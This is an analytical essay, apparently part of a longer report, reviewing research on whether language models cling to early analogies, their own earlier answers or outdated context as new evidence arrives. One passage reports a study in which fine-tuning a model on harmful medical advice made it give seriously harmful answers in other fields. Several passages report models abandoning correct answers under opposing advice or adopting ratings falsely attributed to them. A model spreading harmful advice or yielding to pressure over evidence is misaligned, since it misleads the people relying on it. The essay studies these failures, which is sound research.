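The first step is close to a definition, since in structure mapping, analogies carry over connected systems of relations. The other steps are claims about how models behave, and the evidence for them comes from related tasks. None of these anchoring experiments or studies of triage, forecasting or diagnosis gave a model an analogy for a new event and then followed it through successive reports.

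### The wrong answer to a familiar puzzle

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal an animal and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. The contestant should accept, because switching wins two times out of three. The puzzle is famous because most people think switching makes no difference.

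Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, changed the puzzle so that switching is wrong. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants the "golden" sheep because a billionaire will pay a great deal for it. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, picking at random if there are two. The door reveals the ordinary sheep.

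| Behind the chosen door | Probability at the start | Probability that the host reveals the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

If the contestant has the golden sheep, the host can only reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant has the car, the host could have revealed either sheep. The probability that the golden sheep is behind the chosen door is therefore 2/3, so the contestant should stay, but several models answered that the contestant should switch.

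This is good evidence that a model can carry over an old conclusion when the details that justified it have changed. Nobody had mentioned Monty Hall, so the models presumably made the comparison themselves. But the evidence comes from a single, exceptionally well-known puzzle, which probably makes models unusually likely to give the standard answer, though influenza is very well known too. The models also had every relevant fact from the start, so the result shows that they failed to check the comparison against the new case, but doesn't test whether they would give it up as new evidence arrived.

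Familiarity helped when the old answer was still right. Avena and colleagues also disguised some classic paradoxes without changing their mathematics, and accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. The models that did worst on the disguised versions were ones that didn't reason before answering. A model that didn't use analogies would therefore do worse on many problems. Across 16 model setups, accuracy on a set of 20 counterintuitive problems averaged 0.59, and the best setup, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 0.84. Newer models may well answer the sheep problem correctly.

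### Beasts, viruses and what to read next

A metaphor is a kind of compressed analogy. In experiments by Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), a single metaphorical word about crime affected how people proposed to deal with it and what information they sought. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which a language model's recommendations were harsher when the prompt called crime a beast and more constructive when it called crime a virus. If this effect were general, calling an outbreak a "wave" or an "invasion" could change a model's advice before anyone had named a disease.

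Hu and colleagues measured the effect of metaphors in training data; the beast and the virus are only an illustration. They trained Qwen3-32B on harmful medical advice and counted seriously harmful answers to questions about other subjects. When they hid the metaphors in the training data, 28.8% of answers to security questions were seriously harmful, compared with 47.1% when they hid the same amount of randomly chosen text. For legal questions, the shares were 19.3% and 28.0%. Metaphors apparently helped the model carry a pattern from one field into another, but because this happened during training, it is weak evidence about analogies in a prompt.

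There is better evidence that early information can affect what a model reads next. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) changed only which item came first on a page of search results. When models searched and chose what to open themselves, the change affected nine of them, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the researchers supplied all the evidence instead, they detected an effect in only one of ten models, Qwen3-Next.

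Opening the right document prevented errors for some models but not others. Claude Opus 5 opened one key document in 58 of 200 trials and made no errors in those, but it made errors in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the document in 193 trials and still made errors in 69% of them.

The first search result in these trials was not an analogy. An analogy could have a larger effect on searching, because it suggests what to look up. Someone who likens an illness to influenza may look up vaccine stocks, school closures and last winter's hospital figures, whereas the number 65 doesn't suggest anything to look up about the United Nations. In the CLIMB interviews, a medical version of this, models asked mostly about whichever condition came up first. If searching is the main reason a model holds on to its analogy, it should do so much less when someone else selects the reports.

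### Blurred pictures and the Korean War

The closest laboratory evidence in people is an experiment that Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter published in 1964. They showed adults pictures of ordinary objects and slowly brought the pictures into focus. People who started with a blurred view took longer to recognise the object, and the delay was greater if the early view was blurrier or lasted longer. Bruner and Potter thought this was partly because people found it hard to reject wrong guesses they had made from poor information.

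This resembles an unfolding outbreak much more than the wheel of fortune does. The evidence improves over time, and the early guess is a reasonable response to a poor view. It also involves no numbers, so early interpretations can interfere with later ones without a numerical anchor, at least in people. It is uncertain whether this happens in models. In the triage study, moving the patient's main complaint to the end of the conversation made no reliable difference to the final scores, though we would expect a difference if an early impression blocked later evidence.

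*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, examines the analogies American officials used in deciding what to do in Vietnam in 1965. Officials likened Vietnam to Korea, where the United States had fought fifteen years earlier. The comparison gave them a diagnosis (aggression by a communist north), a sense of what was at stake and a reason to think that intervention could work. It also made them fear that attacking the north too hard would bring in China, as had happened in Korea. Khong argued that this helps explain why they chose to escalate gradually rather than bomb much more heavily or withdraw.

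The Korean comparison gave officials a cause, a remedy and a reason to focus on China's likely reaction, none of which a number could provide. Khong rejected the objection that leaders pick analogies to justify what they already want to do, partly because officials used the analogies in private as well as in public. If the objection is right, dropping the analogy wouldn't have changed the decision. Even if Khong is right, officials had reputations and allies to protect, and a language model doesn't have these reasons to stick with a comparison.

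### Can models tell when a likeness is superficial?

A model that can distinguish deep similarity from superficial similarity has at least the ability to detect that an analogy is failing. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make this distinction in short stories. Each model rated 20 stories by how closely they paralleled another story. The true parallels illustrated the same proverb as that story, sometimes with completely different characters and settings, while some of the false ones resembled it on the surface. In one true pair, the first story has a business owner who recalls early struggles and says that gold goes through the hottest furnace, and the second has a young presenter in a village who grows stronger through repeated setbacks.

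GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both rated a true parallel above a false one about 89% of the time. Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did so 49% and 45% of the time, no better than guessing. So the claim that models can't tell a true parallel from a superficial likeness is reasonable for small models but mostly wrong for stronger ones, at least when someone asks them to compare the two.

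The same study raised the possibility that models have information about likeness that they don't use. On a different task, matching phrases with a parallel structure in sermons, a simple classifier that read the small Llama models' internal states scored 0.93, while the models' answers scored about 0.18. But a classifier given only the distance between the phrases scored 0.98, so the first classifier may have picked up little more than position. For the stories, the classifiers and the small models' answers both scored about 0.35, so there is no sign that the small models' internal states held information about the deeper analogies that their answers left out.

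A model that can compare stories on request may still fail to check its own comparison when nobody asks, or fail to act on the result. In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, some models adopted wrong answers that they had rejected when asked to check them.

### An analogy can be contradicted

There is also good reason to expect analogies to be easier to give up than numbers. The wheel's 65 implies nothing about the United Nations, so nothing people later learn about the United Nations can contradict it. "This is like influenza" implies that influenza tests will be positive, so negative tests count heavily against it. The more an analogy implies, the more ways later reports can contradict it.

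This only helps if the model treats a failed prediction as evidence against the analogy. It could explain the failure away instead. In the port city, the ideal observer gave the negative tests a probability of 0.02 if the illness was influenza-like. Suppose a model decides that doctors must have tested the patients too late, and raises this to 0.3. With everything else the same, the two sets of beliefs develop as follows:

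| | Influenza-like | Like SARS | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer, after the negative tests | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Model that explains the tests away | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Ideal observer, after the report of silent spread | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Model that explains the tests away | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The model makes no arithmetic mistakes and handles the report of silent spread exactly as the ideal observer does. But because it misread one earlier report, it finishes 82% confident in influenza, up from 70% at the start. Late testing does miss some cases of influenza, so a single excuse of this kind could be good medical judgement. It would be more suspicious if the model readily found excuses for reports that contradicted influenza but not for reports that contradicted SARS.

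## Whether the early evidence or the model's own commitment does the holding

A chatbot might still call the port-city illness influenza-like on day nine for at least three reasons. The first reports may weigh too heavily in its answer. Its own earlier answers, which are still in the conversation, may make it more likely to repeat "influenza". Or it may register the negative tests but not use them in its answer.

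Each cause predicts a different result if someone edits the conversation:

| Possible cause | What should free the model | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Early reports weigh too much | Moving those reports to the end | Deleting the model's earlier answers |
| The model's own answer holds it | Deleting that answer, or crediting it to someone else | Changing the order of the reports |
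| The model doesn't use newer information it has registered | Directing it to the newest report | Deleting its earlier answers |

Early evidence and the model's own commitment can overlap as causes. A chatbot's earlier answers repeat the word "influenza", so deleting them removes its commitment to that analogy and also a lot of outdated text.

### Hiding a model's answer from it

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether giving an answer makes a model more likely to keep it. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt repeated the question and added advice from another language model, along with that model's accuracy. This adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its accuracy between 50% and 100% and have its advice agree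 with the first answer, oppose it or be blank.

The model could see its own first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Hiding the answer this way wouldn't work with people, who remember what they have just said, but a language model only has its context, so the "xx" removed the answer completely. The researchers still had the output probabilities from the first round and used them as the model's initial confidence.

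Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when that answer was visible. With blank advice, it never changed a visible answer. With opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones.

Sticking to an answer isn't a mistake in itself, so the researchers compared the model with an ideal observer. If the model starts with confidence $c$ in its answer and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, its confidence should become

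$$\frac{(1-a)\,c}{(1-a)\,c + a\,(1-c)}$$

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should drop to 63% and it should keep its answer. With its answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as an ideal observer's after opposing advice. A change of that size would take it from 80% to 37%, and it would switch answers. After supporting advice, its updates were only about 1.1 times the ideal size.

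Gemma even reacted to worthless advice. An adviser who is right half the time provides no information about a two-way choice. Yet when Gemma's initial confidence was below about 77%, opposing advice from such an adviser changed most of its hidden answers.

The table gives the average difference between each model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal observer's. A positive figure means the model was too confident.

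| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| None | Visible | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Opposing | Visible | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Gemma 3 27B looks almost ideal in the last row only because it gave too much weight to both its own answer and the adviser's objection, and the two errors cancelled out. In GPT-4o, the overreaction to objections was the larger error. After opposing advice, it changed 83.8% of its answers when they were visible, nearly as many as the 87.9% it changed when they were hidden. So a model can be firmly committed to an answer while nobody objects and still give way at the first objection. News reports rarely tell a chatbot that it is wrong, so its commitment may hold better against news than against a user who disagrees.

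### Copying, or ownership?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying its visible answer without processing the question again. They asked it which of two numbers was even, which it could always get right, and showed it the wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so its output still depended on the question. But it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, and few analogies are as easy to check as whether a number is even.

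The effect disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. This is the best evidence that models treat their own answers differently from other text. It also separates the effect from numerical anchoring, which even a random number can cause. The comparison is imperfect because they also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown.

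The reasoning model o1-preview was also more likely to keep an answer it could see. It changed 18.1% of visible answers, compared with 42.6% of hidden ones.

All of these models are old now. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) ran a related test on eight models, some of them newer. The models rated moral dilemmas from 1 to 7. The researchers then presented a different rating as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI, and counted how often the model came to prefer that rating to its original one.

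GPT-4o adopted the rating 91% of the time when it was supposedly GPT-4o's own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. The effect was much smaller in five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They adopted the rating 12% to 42% of the time when it was supposedly their own, only 5 to 27 percentage points more often than when it was another AI's.

This isn't a replication, since moral dilemmas have no agreed answers and the models had never given the ratings attributed to them. Newer models may be better at discounting false claims about their earlier answers. In a real conversation, a chatbot's earlier answers are its own, so there is no false claim to discount.

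Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original choice. Seven of the eight models still preferred the planted rating in 26% to 47% of the cases where they had adopted it. The way the researchers had first presented the rating had no detectable effect on whether the models kept it.

### Does one answer commit a model to others?

If saying "influenza-like" commits a chatbot only to those words, it could repeat them and still give good advice about isolation.

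Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted "yes" or "no" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, then asked the model a different question about chess. In 21 of 22 open models, the inserted answer had a modest effect, changing the probability of "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points.

The effect often went in the opposite direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely in only 19% of question pairs. Sometimes this makes sense, since someone who calls chess a sport might be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But in one version of Qwen3-4B, the second answer moved in the same direction as the first in 12% of pairs when the model played a survey respondent and in 81% when it played a helpful assistant. So a chatbot that has said "influenza-like" won't necessarily give answers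 about silent spread that fit influenza, and its first answer could even push them the other way.

### Reasoning that starts from a guess

A model could also become committed within a single answer, before anyone has seen it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this hypothesis lock-in. In their account, the model draws an initial hypothesis $h_0$ and then writes its reasoning around it:

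$$R_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, h_0, R_1, \ldots, R_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $R_t$ is the next piece of reasoning. Each piece depends on the hypothesis and on earlier pieces that mostly support it, so a contradiction becomes less likely as the text grows. The model's stated confidence is then high because its reasoning is consistent. If this is right, a chatbot that begins with "this looks like influenza" will become more confident in that diagnosis by writing more about it, even without new evidence.

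The evidence they offer is weak. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions and asked for four amounts of reasoning. On their account, once a model commits to a hypothesis, further reasoning should raise its confidence but not its accuracy. Instead, accuracy rose from 46.1% with no reasoning to 73.9% with the most, and the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.25. In the account's favour, accuracy fell from 73.2% with brief reasoning to 65.3% with medium reasoning, and the model gave one wrong answer with full confidence after brief reasoning. Only 42% of responses were usable, and the researchers accept that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through their reasoning.

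The paper's calibration figures also can't be right. It defines calibration error as an average of absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, which can't be smaller than the overall gap. Yet it reports an error of 0.044 for the condition where the overall gap was 0.49.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models typically make several temporary guesses and then settle on an answer, often in a single step and well before they stop writing. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that models changed preference an average of 6.0 times before settling, usually around the middle of their reasoning. In one experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 4% of the answers a model eventually got right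 were available after its first step.

These results suggest that models often stop considering alternatives before they stop writing, but usually not at their first guess. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that on some tasks they commit to an answer from the start. Its experiments detected the coming answer in a model's internal state before the reasoning began, and altering that state changed the answer. Perhaps models commit early when a question seems familiar, as one about a respiratory outbreak might, and consider alternatives for longer when it doesn't, but none of these studies tested that.

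### Agents that read the same pages

An agent that searches for its own evidence can get stuck in more ways. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B research 100 questions, ten times each, and compared its internal states at the fourth step across the ten runs. When the states were more alike, the runs varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). The agent seemed to settle on an approach early and then follow it.

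The runs were alike largely because the agent had read the same things. The similarity of the text the runs retrieved predicted their behaviour better than their internal states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After the researchers controlled for that similarity, the internal states no longer predicted behaviour reliably (0.09).

Settling wasn't a sign of error either. Similarity averaged 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, on a scale where 1 means identical states. That difference could easily be chance. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs 28% less variable than adding filler text of the same length, but didn't detectably change accuracy. Mehta and Datta never observed an agent rejecting a correction, so they could not show that any of this commitment was premature.

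Ten copies of a chatbot might therefore all call the port-city illness influenza because a search engine gave them the same page about influenza. The CLIMB interviews also suggest that the early evidence has an effect of its own, since even a fresh copy of the model with no earlier hypothesis favoured the opening condition. Deleting the chatbot's earlier answers wouldn't solve this problem, because the evidence it had collected would still be one-sided.

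### New information that doesn't reach the answer

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (September 2026) studied models that give outdated answers even when the correct one is in the prompt. For example, a user might say they eat gluten-free food, later switch to a Mediterranean diet, and then ask the model what they currently prefer. In a simple version with repeated changes, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were old values of the right item. The model was nearly perfect on equally long prompts without changes, so prompt length wasn't the problem.

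The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the current value from the model's internal state as it answers. When Qwen gave an outdated preference, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 82.2%. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 3% to 6%. So the new information was inside the model, although a probe can't show whether the model was using it.

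What seems to go wrong is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. When Qwen answered wrongly, old values received a larger share of the attention that went to old and current values, by 19.4 percentage points. In the simplified model that Guo and colleagues use to explain this, the chance of giving a value equals its share of attention:

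$$\frac{P(\text{current value})}{P(\text{any old value})} = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}}$$

The current value has score $s_c$, the $k$ old values have scores $s_j$, and $T$ controls how much differences in score matter. Suppose the current value gets three times as much attention as each old one. It then gets 75% of the total attention when there is one old value, but only 3/11, or 27%, when there are eight. The old values together can therefore outweigh the current one, even though each gets less attention.

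Shifting attention towards the current value raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 89% without making any correct answer wrong. This is good evidence that attention causes many of the errors. The method has to identify the current value in advance, so it isn't yet a general remedy. A cruder version corrected only 13 of Qwen2.5-14B's 491 outdated answers.

When models erred, they mostly returned the most recent old value or one that the dialogue had mentioned again, which doesn't look like attachment to a first reading. When an old preference came up again just before the question, Qwen gave an outdated answer at least 75% of the time. Making clear that it was a past preference reduced this to 25.5%. A headline saying that doctors no longer suspect influenza also repeats the word "influenza", and could conceivably have the same effect.

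Stronger models fail on harder versions. After reading logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both got all 40 right when given a snapshot of that state. These models may have failed for a different reason, losing track of the operations instead of tracking them correctly and then choosing an old value. The researchers couldn't inspect the models' internal states to check.

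In all these tasks, a later statement replaces an earlier one by definition. But a negative influenza test doesn't cancel a report of fever and coughing, so the model has to weigh the two. A model might select the latest value perfectly and still be bad at weighing evidence.

### When someone withdraws a reason

Suppose the chatbot first chose influenza because a hospital reported positive tests, and the hospital now says the samples were contaminated. The chatbot should disregard those tests but not necessarily drop influenza, because other reports may still support it.

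In November 2026, Park, Lim and Choi tested ten open models on this question (*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*). In their simplest task, the model must pick the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. The model picks candidate B, who has priority, and the user then withdraws that priority. If B also has the highest score, the model should still pick B.

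The table shows average accuracy. The figures in brackets are for models that wrote a short explanation before their second answer.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | After, when the answer should stay | After, when the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% (74.5%) | 93.1% (91.8%) |
| Tracking a changing situation (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% (79.8%) | 56.4% (80.1%) |
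| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% (53.5%) | 81.3% (80.9%) |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% (41.2%) | 42.3% (58.4%) |

On the candidate task, the models mostly gave up an answer that was still right. Their earlier answer was visible, so if commitment were the main influence, they should have kept it. They may have treated the withdrawal as a sign that they were wrong, much as GPT-4o did with opposing advice.

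Models varied widely around these averages. Qwen3-14B kept the right candidate in only 17.1% of the cases where it should have, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 91.1%. Gemma 3 12B, which stuck to its visible answers about latitudes, did well here, keeping the right candidate 75.2% of the time and changing correctly 99.9% of the time. So how strongly a model sticks to its answers in one task doesn't predict whether it will fail to revise them in another.

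Park and colleagues also tried to find out what the models relied on by blocking attention from the last position in the prompt to either the original evidence or the model's earlier answer. On the candidate task, when the answer should have stayed the same, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, while blocking the earlier answer raised it by 0.9. The earlier answer may have done little to keep the models from changing their answers, but information can reach the final answer by other routes, and the researchers caution against a causal reading. The other tasks showed no consistent difference. Asking models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points when the answer should have stayed the same.

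### Which causes could hold an analogy?

Of the three causes, a model's attachment to its own answer has the best experimental support, because hiding the answer or attributing it to someone else changed what Gemma did. The effect may be smaller in newer models. It also would not have shown up in the triage study or the experiments with scientific evidence, where the model could not see its earlier judgements. Those results may therefore overstate how flexible models are in a week-long conversation.

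The idea that models give evidence too much weight simply because it comes first has less support. The order of the evidence mattered little in the triage study, or for the frontier models in the experiments with scientific evidence. Misleading early findings had some lasting effect on diagnoses, but early evidence probably does more harm by influencing what a model looks up next.

The failure to use newer information is well established for small open models and simple facts. For analogies, this cause and the other two remain conjectures, because none of these experiments gave a model an analogy that later reports undermined. An analogy might be harder for a model to revise than a latitude, since by day nine the conversation may contain a week of advice based on influenza.

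## How to test whether a model leaves an analogy in time

Suppose researchers give a chatbot the influenza analogy, then send it reports that count against the analogy, and it switches to SARS on day six. To judge whether that is slow, they need a standard of comparison, which could be an ideal observer, human forecasters, the eventual outcome or the consistency of the chatbot's own beliefs. The same switch can be slow by one of these standards but not by another.

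### Slow compared with what?

Comparing a model with an ideal observer is the most exact test, because researchers can calculate which report should make the observer switch analogies. But that report depends on the starting probabilities. A model that initially rated influenza 50 times as probable as SARS should still slightly favour influenza after the first two port-city reports. The observer in the port-city table started at 2.8 to 1, so this model would seem to switch late by comparison even if it had updated perfectly.

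Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this effect in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*. They trained small networks to predict sequences, a quarter of which followed a richer kind of rule than the rest. They then trained some of the networks further on sequences without the richer rules, and those networks detected a richer rule seven steps later than an ideal observer who knew how common such rules were. An ideal observer who started with the networks' lower prior probability for richer rules would have been just as late, so the delay came from that prior rather than from a failure to use the evidence.

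Nobody knows the likelihoods for real events, so human forecasters are a natural standard, and EvolveCast used them as one. This standard fails when the forecasters share a bad analogy. If they all expected influenza, as British officials did before Covid-19, the first model to drop that analogy would appear to overreact.

The outcome of an event doesn't show when a single forecast should have changed. The day before the 2016 US election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning. She lost, but a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten. A model that compared a new illness to SARS on day one for no good reason would look right if the illness turned out to be like SARS. This kind of luck averages out only over many events.

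Checking a model's beliefs against one another doesn't require knowing the right answer, but some very bad reasoners pass. A chatbot that puts the probability of influenza at 70% every day, whatever the reports contain, would pass a test for predictable changes because its estimate never changes.

### What accurate human forecasters do

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on how good forecasters revise. It studied 515 people who answered questions about world politics in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time. Each forecast counted toward their score every day until they replaced it, so each day of delay in reacting to news made the score worse.

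Forecasters who made small, frequent changes had an average Brier score of 0.292, compared with 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent ones. On this scale, 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. People who often re-entered the same forecast did slightly worse than others.

A model that starts with a bad analogy has a lot to correct, so it should not change its mind in small steps. In the port city, the negative tests alone should cut the probability of influenza from 0.75 to 0.06. The forecasters who made small changes had less to correct because they were more accurate from the start. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every change shrunk by up to 30%, the final forecasts got worse, by as much as 4%. Larger changes would have made 65% of forecasters more accurate in the end, though the average gain was tiny.

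Frequent updaters are more relevant to timing. Their first forecasts were no better than other people's, but their last ones were much better. They also clicked on more news links, which suggests they improved partly by reading more.

Judged by outcomes, the forecasters in the study changed their probabilities slightly too little. But Atanasov and colleagues also applied a consistency check, under which the squared changes in a rational forecaster's probabilities should add up, on average, to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the first forecast. By that check, the forecasters changed their probabilities too much, especially those who made large changes. Perhaps they moved back and forth over unimportant news but still moved too little overall in the direction the evidence supported.

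These results don't show whether anyone dropped an analogy on time, because nobody recorded which past cases the forecasters had in mind or calculated when each forecast should have changed. Many of the clues in the tournament were subtle, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to fields such as drug trials, where a few announcements contain most of the information. An outbreak with laboratory results may be more like a drug trial in this respect.

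### Predicting one's own change of mind

If a doctor is 75% sure of influenza today and expects to be 85% sure tomorrow, she already has a reason to be 85% sure now. A rational reasoner's expected change of belief is therefore zero, whatever the current belief $p$:

$$E[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p] = 0$$

This is the martingale property. People often summarise it by saying that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its own next update, but that is only true on average. After the first port-city report, the ideal observer puts influenza at 0.75 and can work out what each possible test result would do:

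| Influenza tests | Probability of this result | Belief in influenza afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Negative | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The observer should expect its belief to rise from 0.75 to 0.97 about three times in four, and otherwise to fall to 0.06. Because the fall is much larger than the rise, the average belief stays at about 0.75 (0.76 × 0.97 + 0.24 × 0.06).

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test for entrenchment. They record a model's belief before and after some reasoning on many questions, then fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

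$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

The slope, $\beta_1$, is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that initially high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, as they would if the model were entrenched. A negative score means that initially high beliefs tend to fall relative to low ones.

Here is the calculation for four invented questions:

| Belief before | Belief after | Change | Belief before, minus the average of 0.5 | Product of the last two columns |
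|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.3 | 0.015 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | +0.01 | −0.1 | −0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.01 | +0.1 | −0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 | +0.3 | 0.015 |

The products sum to 0.028 and the squares of the fourth column sum to 0.20, so the score is 0.028/0.20 = 0.14. We don't need to subtract the average change because it is zero here. On average, when a belief starts 10 percentage points higher, its change is 1.4 points more positive.

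He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. Each model reasoned with no special instructions, with a prompt to question its own view, and with a prompt to defend it. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings. Oddly, all three negative scores came from paper reviews with the prompt to defend.

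The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. (The paper gives 0.086 for paper reviews, apparently by dropping the minus signs. With them, the average is about 0.057.) These scores are small, but they apply to each step of reasoning. If the same slope held for ten steps, a gap of 10 points between two forecasts would grow to about 14 points, and the same gap between two opinions to about 27.

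Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts. Telling the models to question their own views barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, about half the scores were negative, and none was reliably different from zero.

### What the score leaves out

The models in these experiments received no new outside evidence between one belief and the next; they only reasoned further. The results are therefore good evidence that further reasoning tended to strengthen older models' existing leanings, but they don't show how a model responds to new evidence, such as a laboratory report.

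It is also not entirely clear whether the score measured the beliefs of the model being tested or those of the judge. The judge was another model, usually GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and estimated a probability after each step. It was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer. If the reasoning is one-sided, the judge's estimate may move closer to the conclusion with every paragraph, even if the model that wrote the reasoning had settled on that conclusion at the start.

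A model can get a positive slope without being biased toward its first view. If its forecasts start near 50% and, as the model reasons, move further from 50% in the same direction, the slope will be positive even if the later forecasts are more accurate.

Errors in measuring beliefs push the score the other way. If a reading happens to be too high, the next one will probably be lower, and this looks like a belief moving back towards the middle. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the size of this bias. For a perfectly rational reasoner, the measured score tends towards

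$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{V + \sigma^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true beliefs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement errors. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have one of 0.05, this is −0.0025/0.0425, or about −0.06. Errors of that size would turn a true score of 0.037 into about −0.02.

The positive scores He and colleagues found may therefore be too low. However, the formula assumes the errors at different steps are independent. Their judge gave all its probabilities in one reply, so an error at one step probably carried over to the next, which would reduce the bias.

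Akke and colleagues correct for the bias by using the belief from one step earlier, whose error has nothing to do with the errors in the current change:

$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta b_t,\, b_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,\, b_{t-1})}$$

A simulated rational reasoner scored −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after it.

They then applied the corrected score to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models chose experiments in chemistry and biology and saw real results after each batch. The scores were negative at every step, so the models were overreacting. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones. The same measure therefore showed entrenchment when models only reasoned and over-updating when they received new data. The models and tasks also differed, so new data may not fully explain the difference, but it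 would be unwise to use He and colleagues' results to predict how a chatbot will treat news.

### Cases with a known right moment

A better test would give a model an analogy, then send it reports one at a time and check its answer after each. Researchers would first write outbreaks for which they know how likely each report is under each kind of disease. They could invent three kinds of disease and give the model a file of past outbreaks showing, for example, that influenza tests came back negative in one of 50 outbreaks of the first kind. They would then draw the reports for each new outbreak at random, at the rates in the file, and calculate what an ideal observer would believe after each report.

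A model is less likely to stick with an invented disease as its analogy than with influenza, which appears many thousands of times in its training data. A second set of cases should therefore use real diseases, with likelihoods that experts agree on in advance. A third set could use real events from after the model's training ended. Nobody would know the likelihoods for these events, so researchers would have to compare the model's answers with human forecasts and actual outcomes.

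Researchers could also ask the model for its own priors and likelihoods, then check whether it switches analogies when those probabilities imply it should. Each question should go to a separate copy of the model, because *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that answers changed substantially depending on whether likelihoods were requested before or after the other probabilities.

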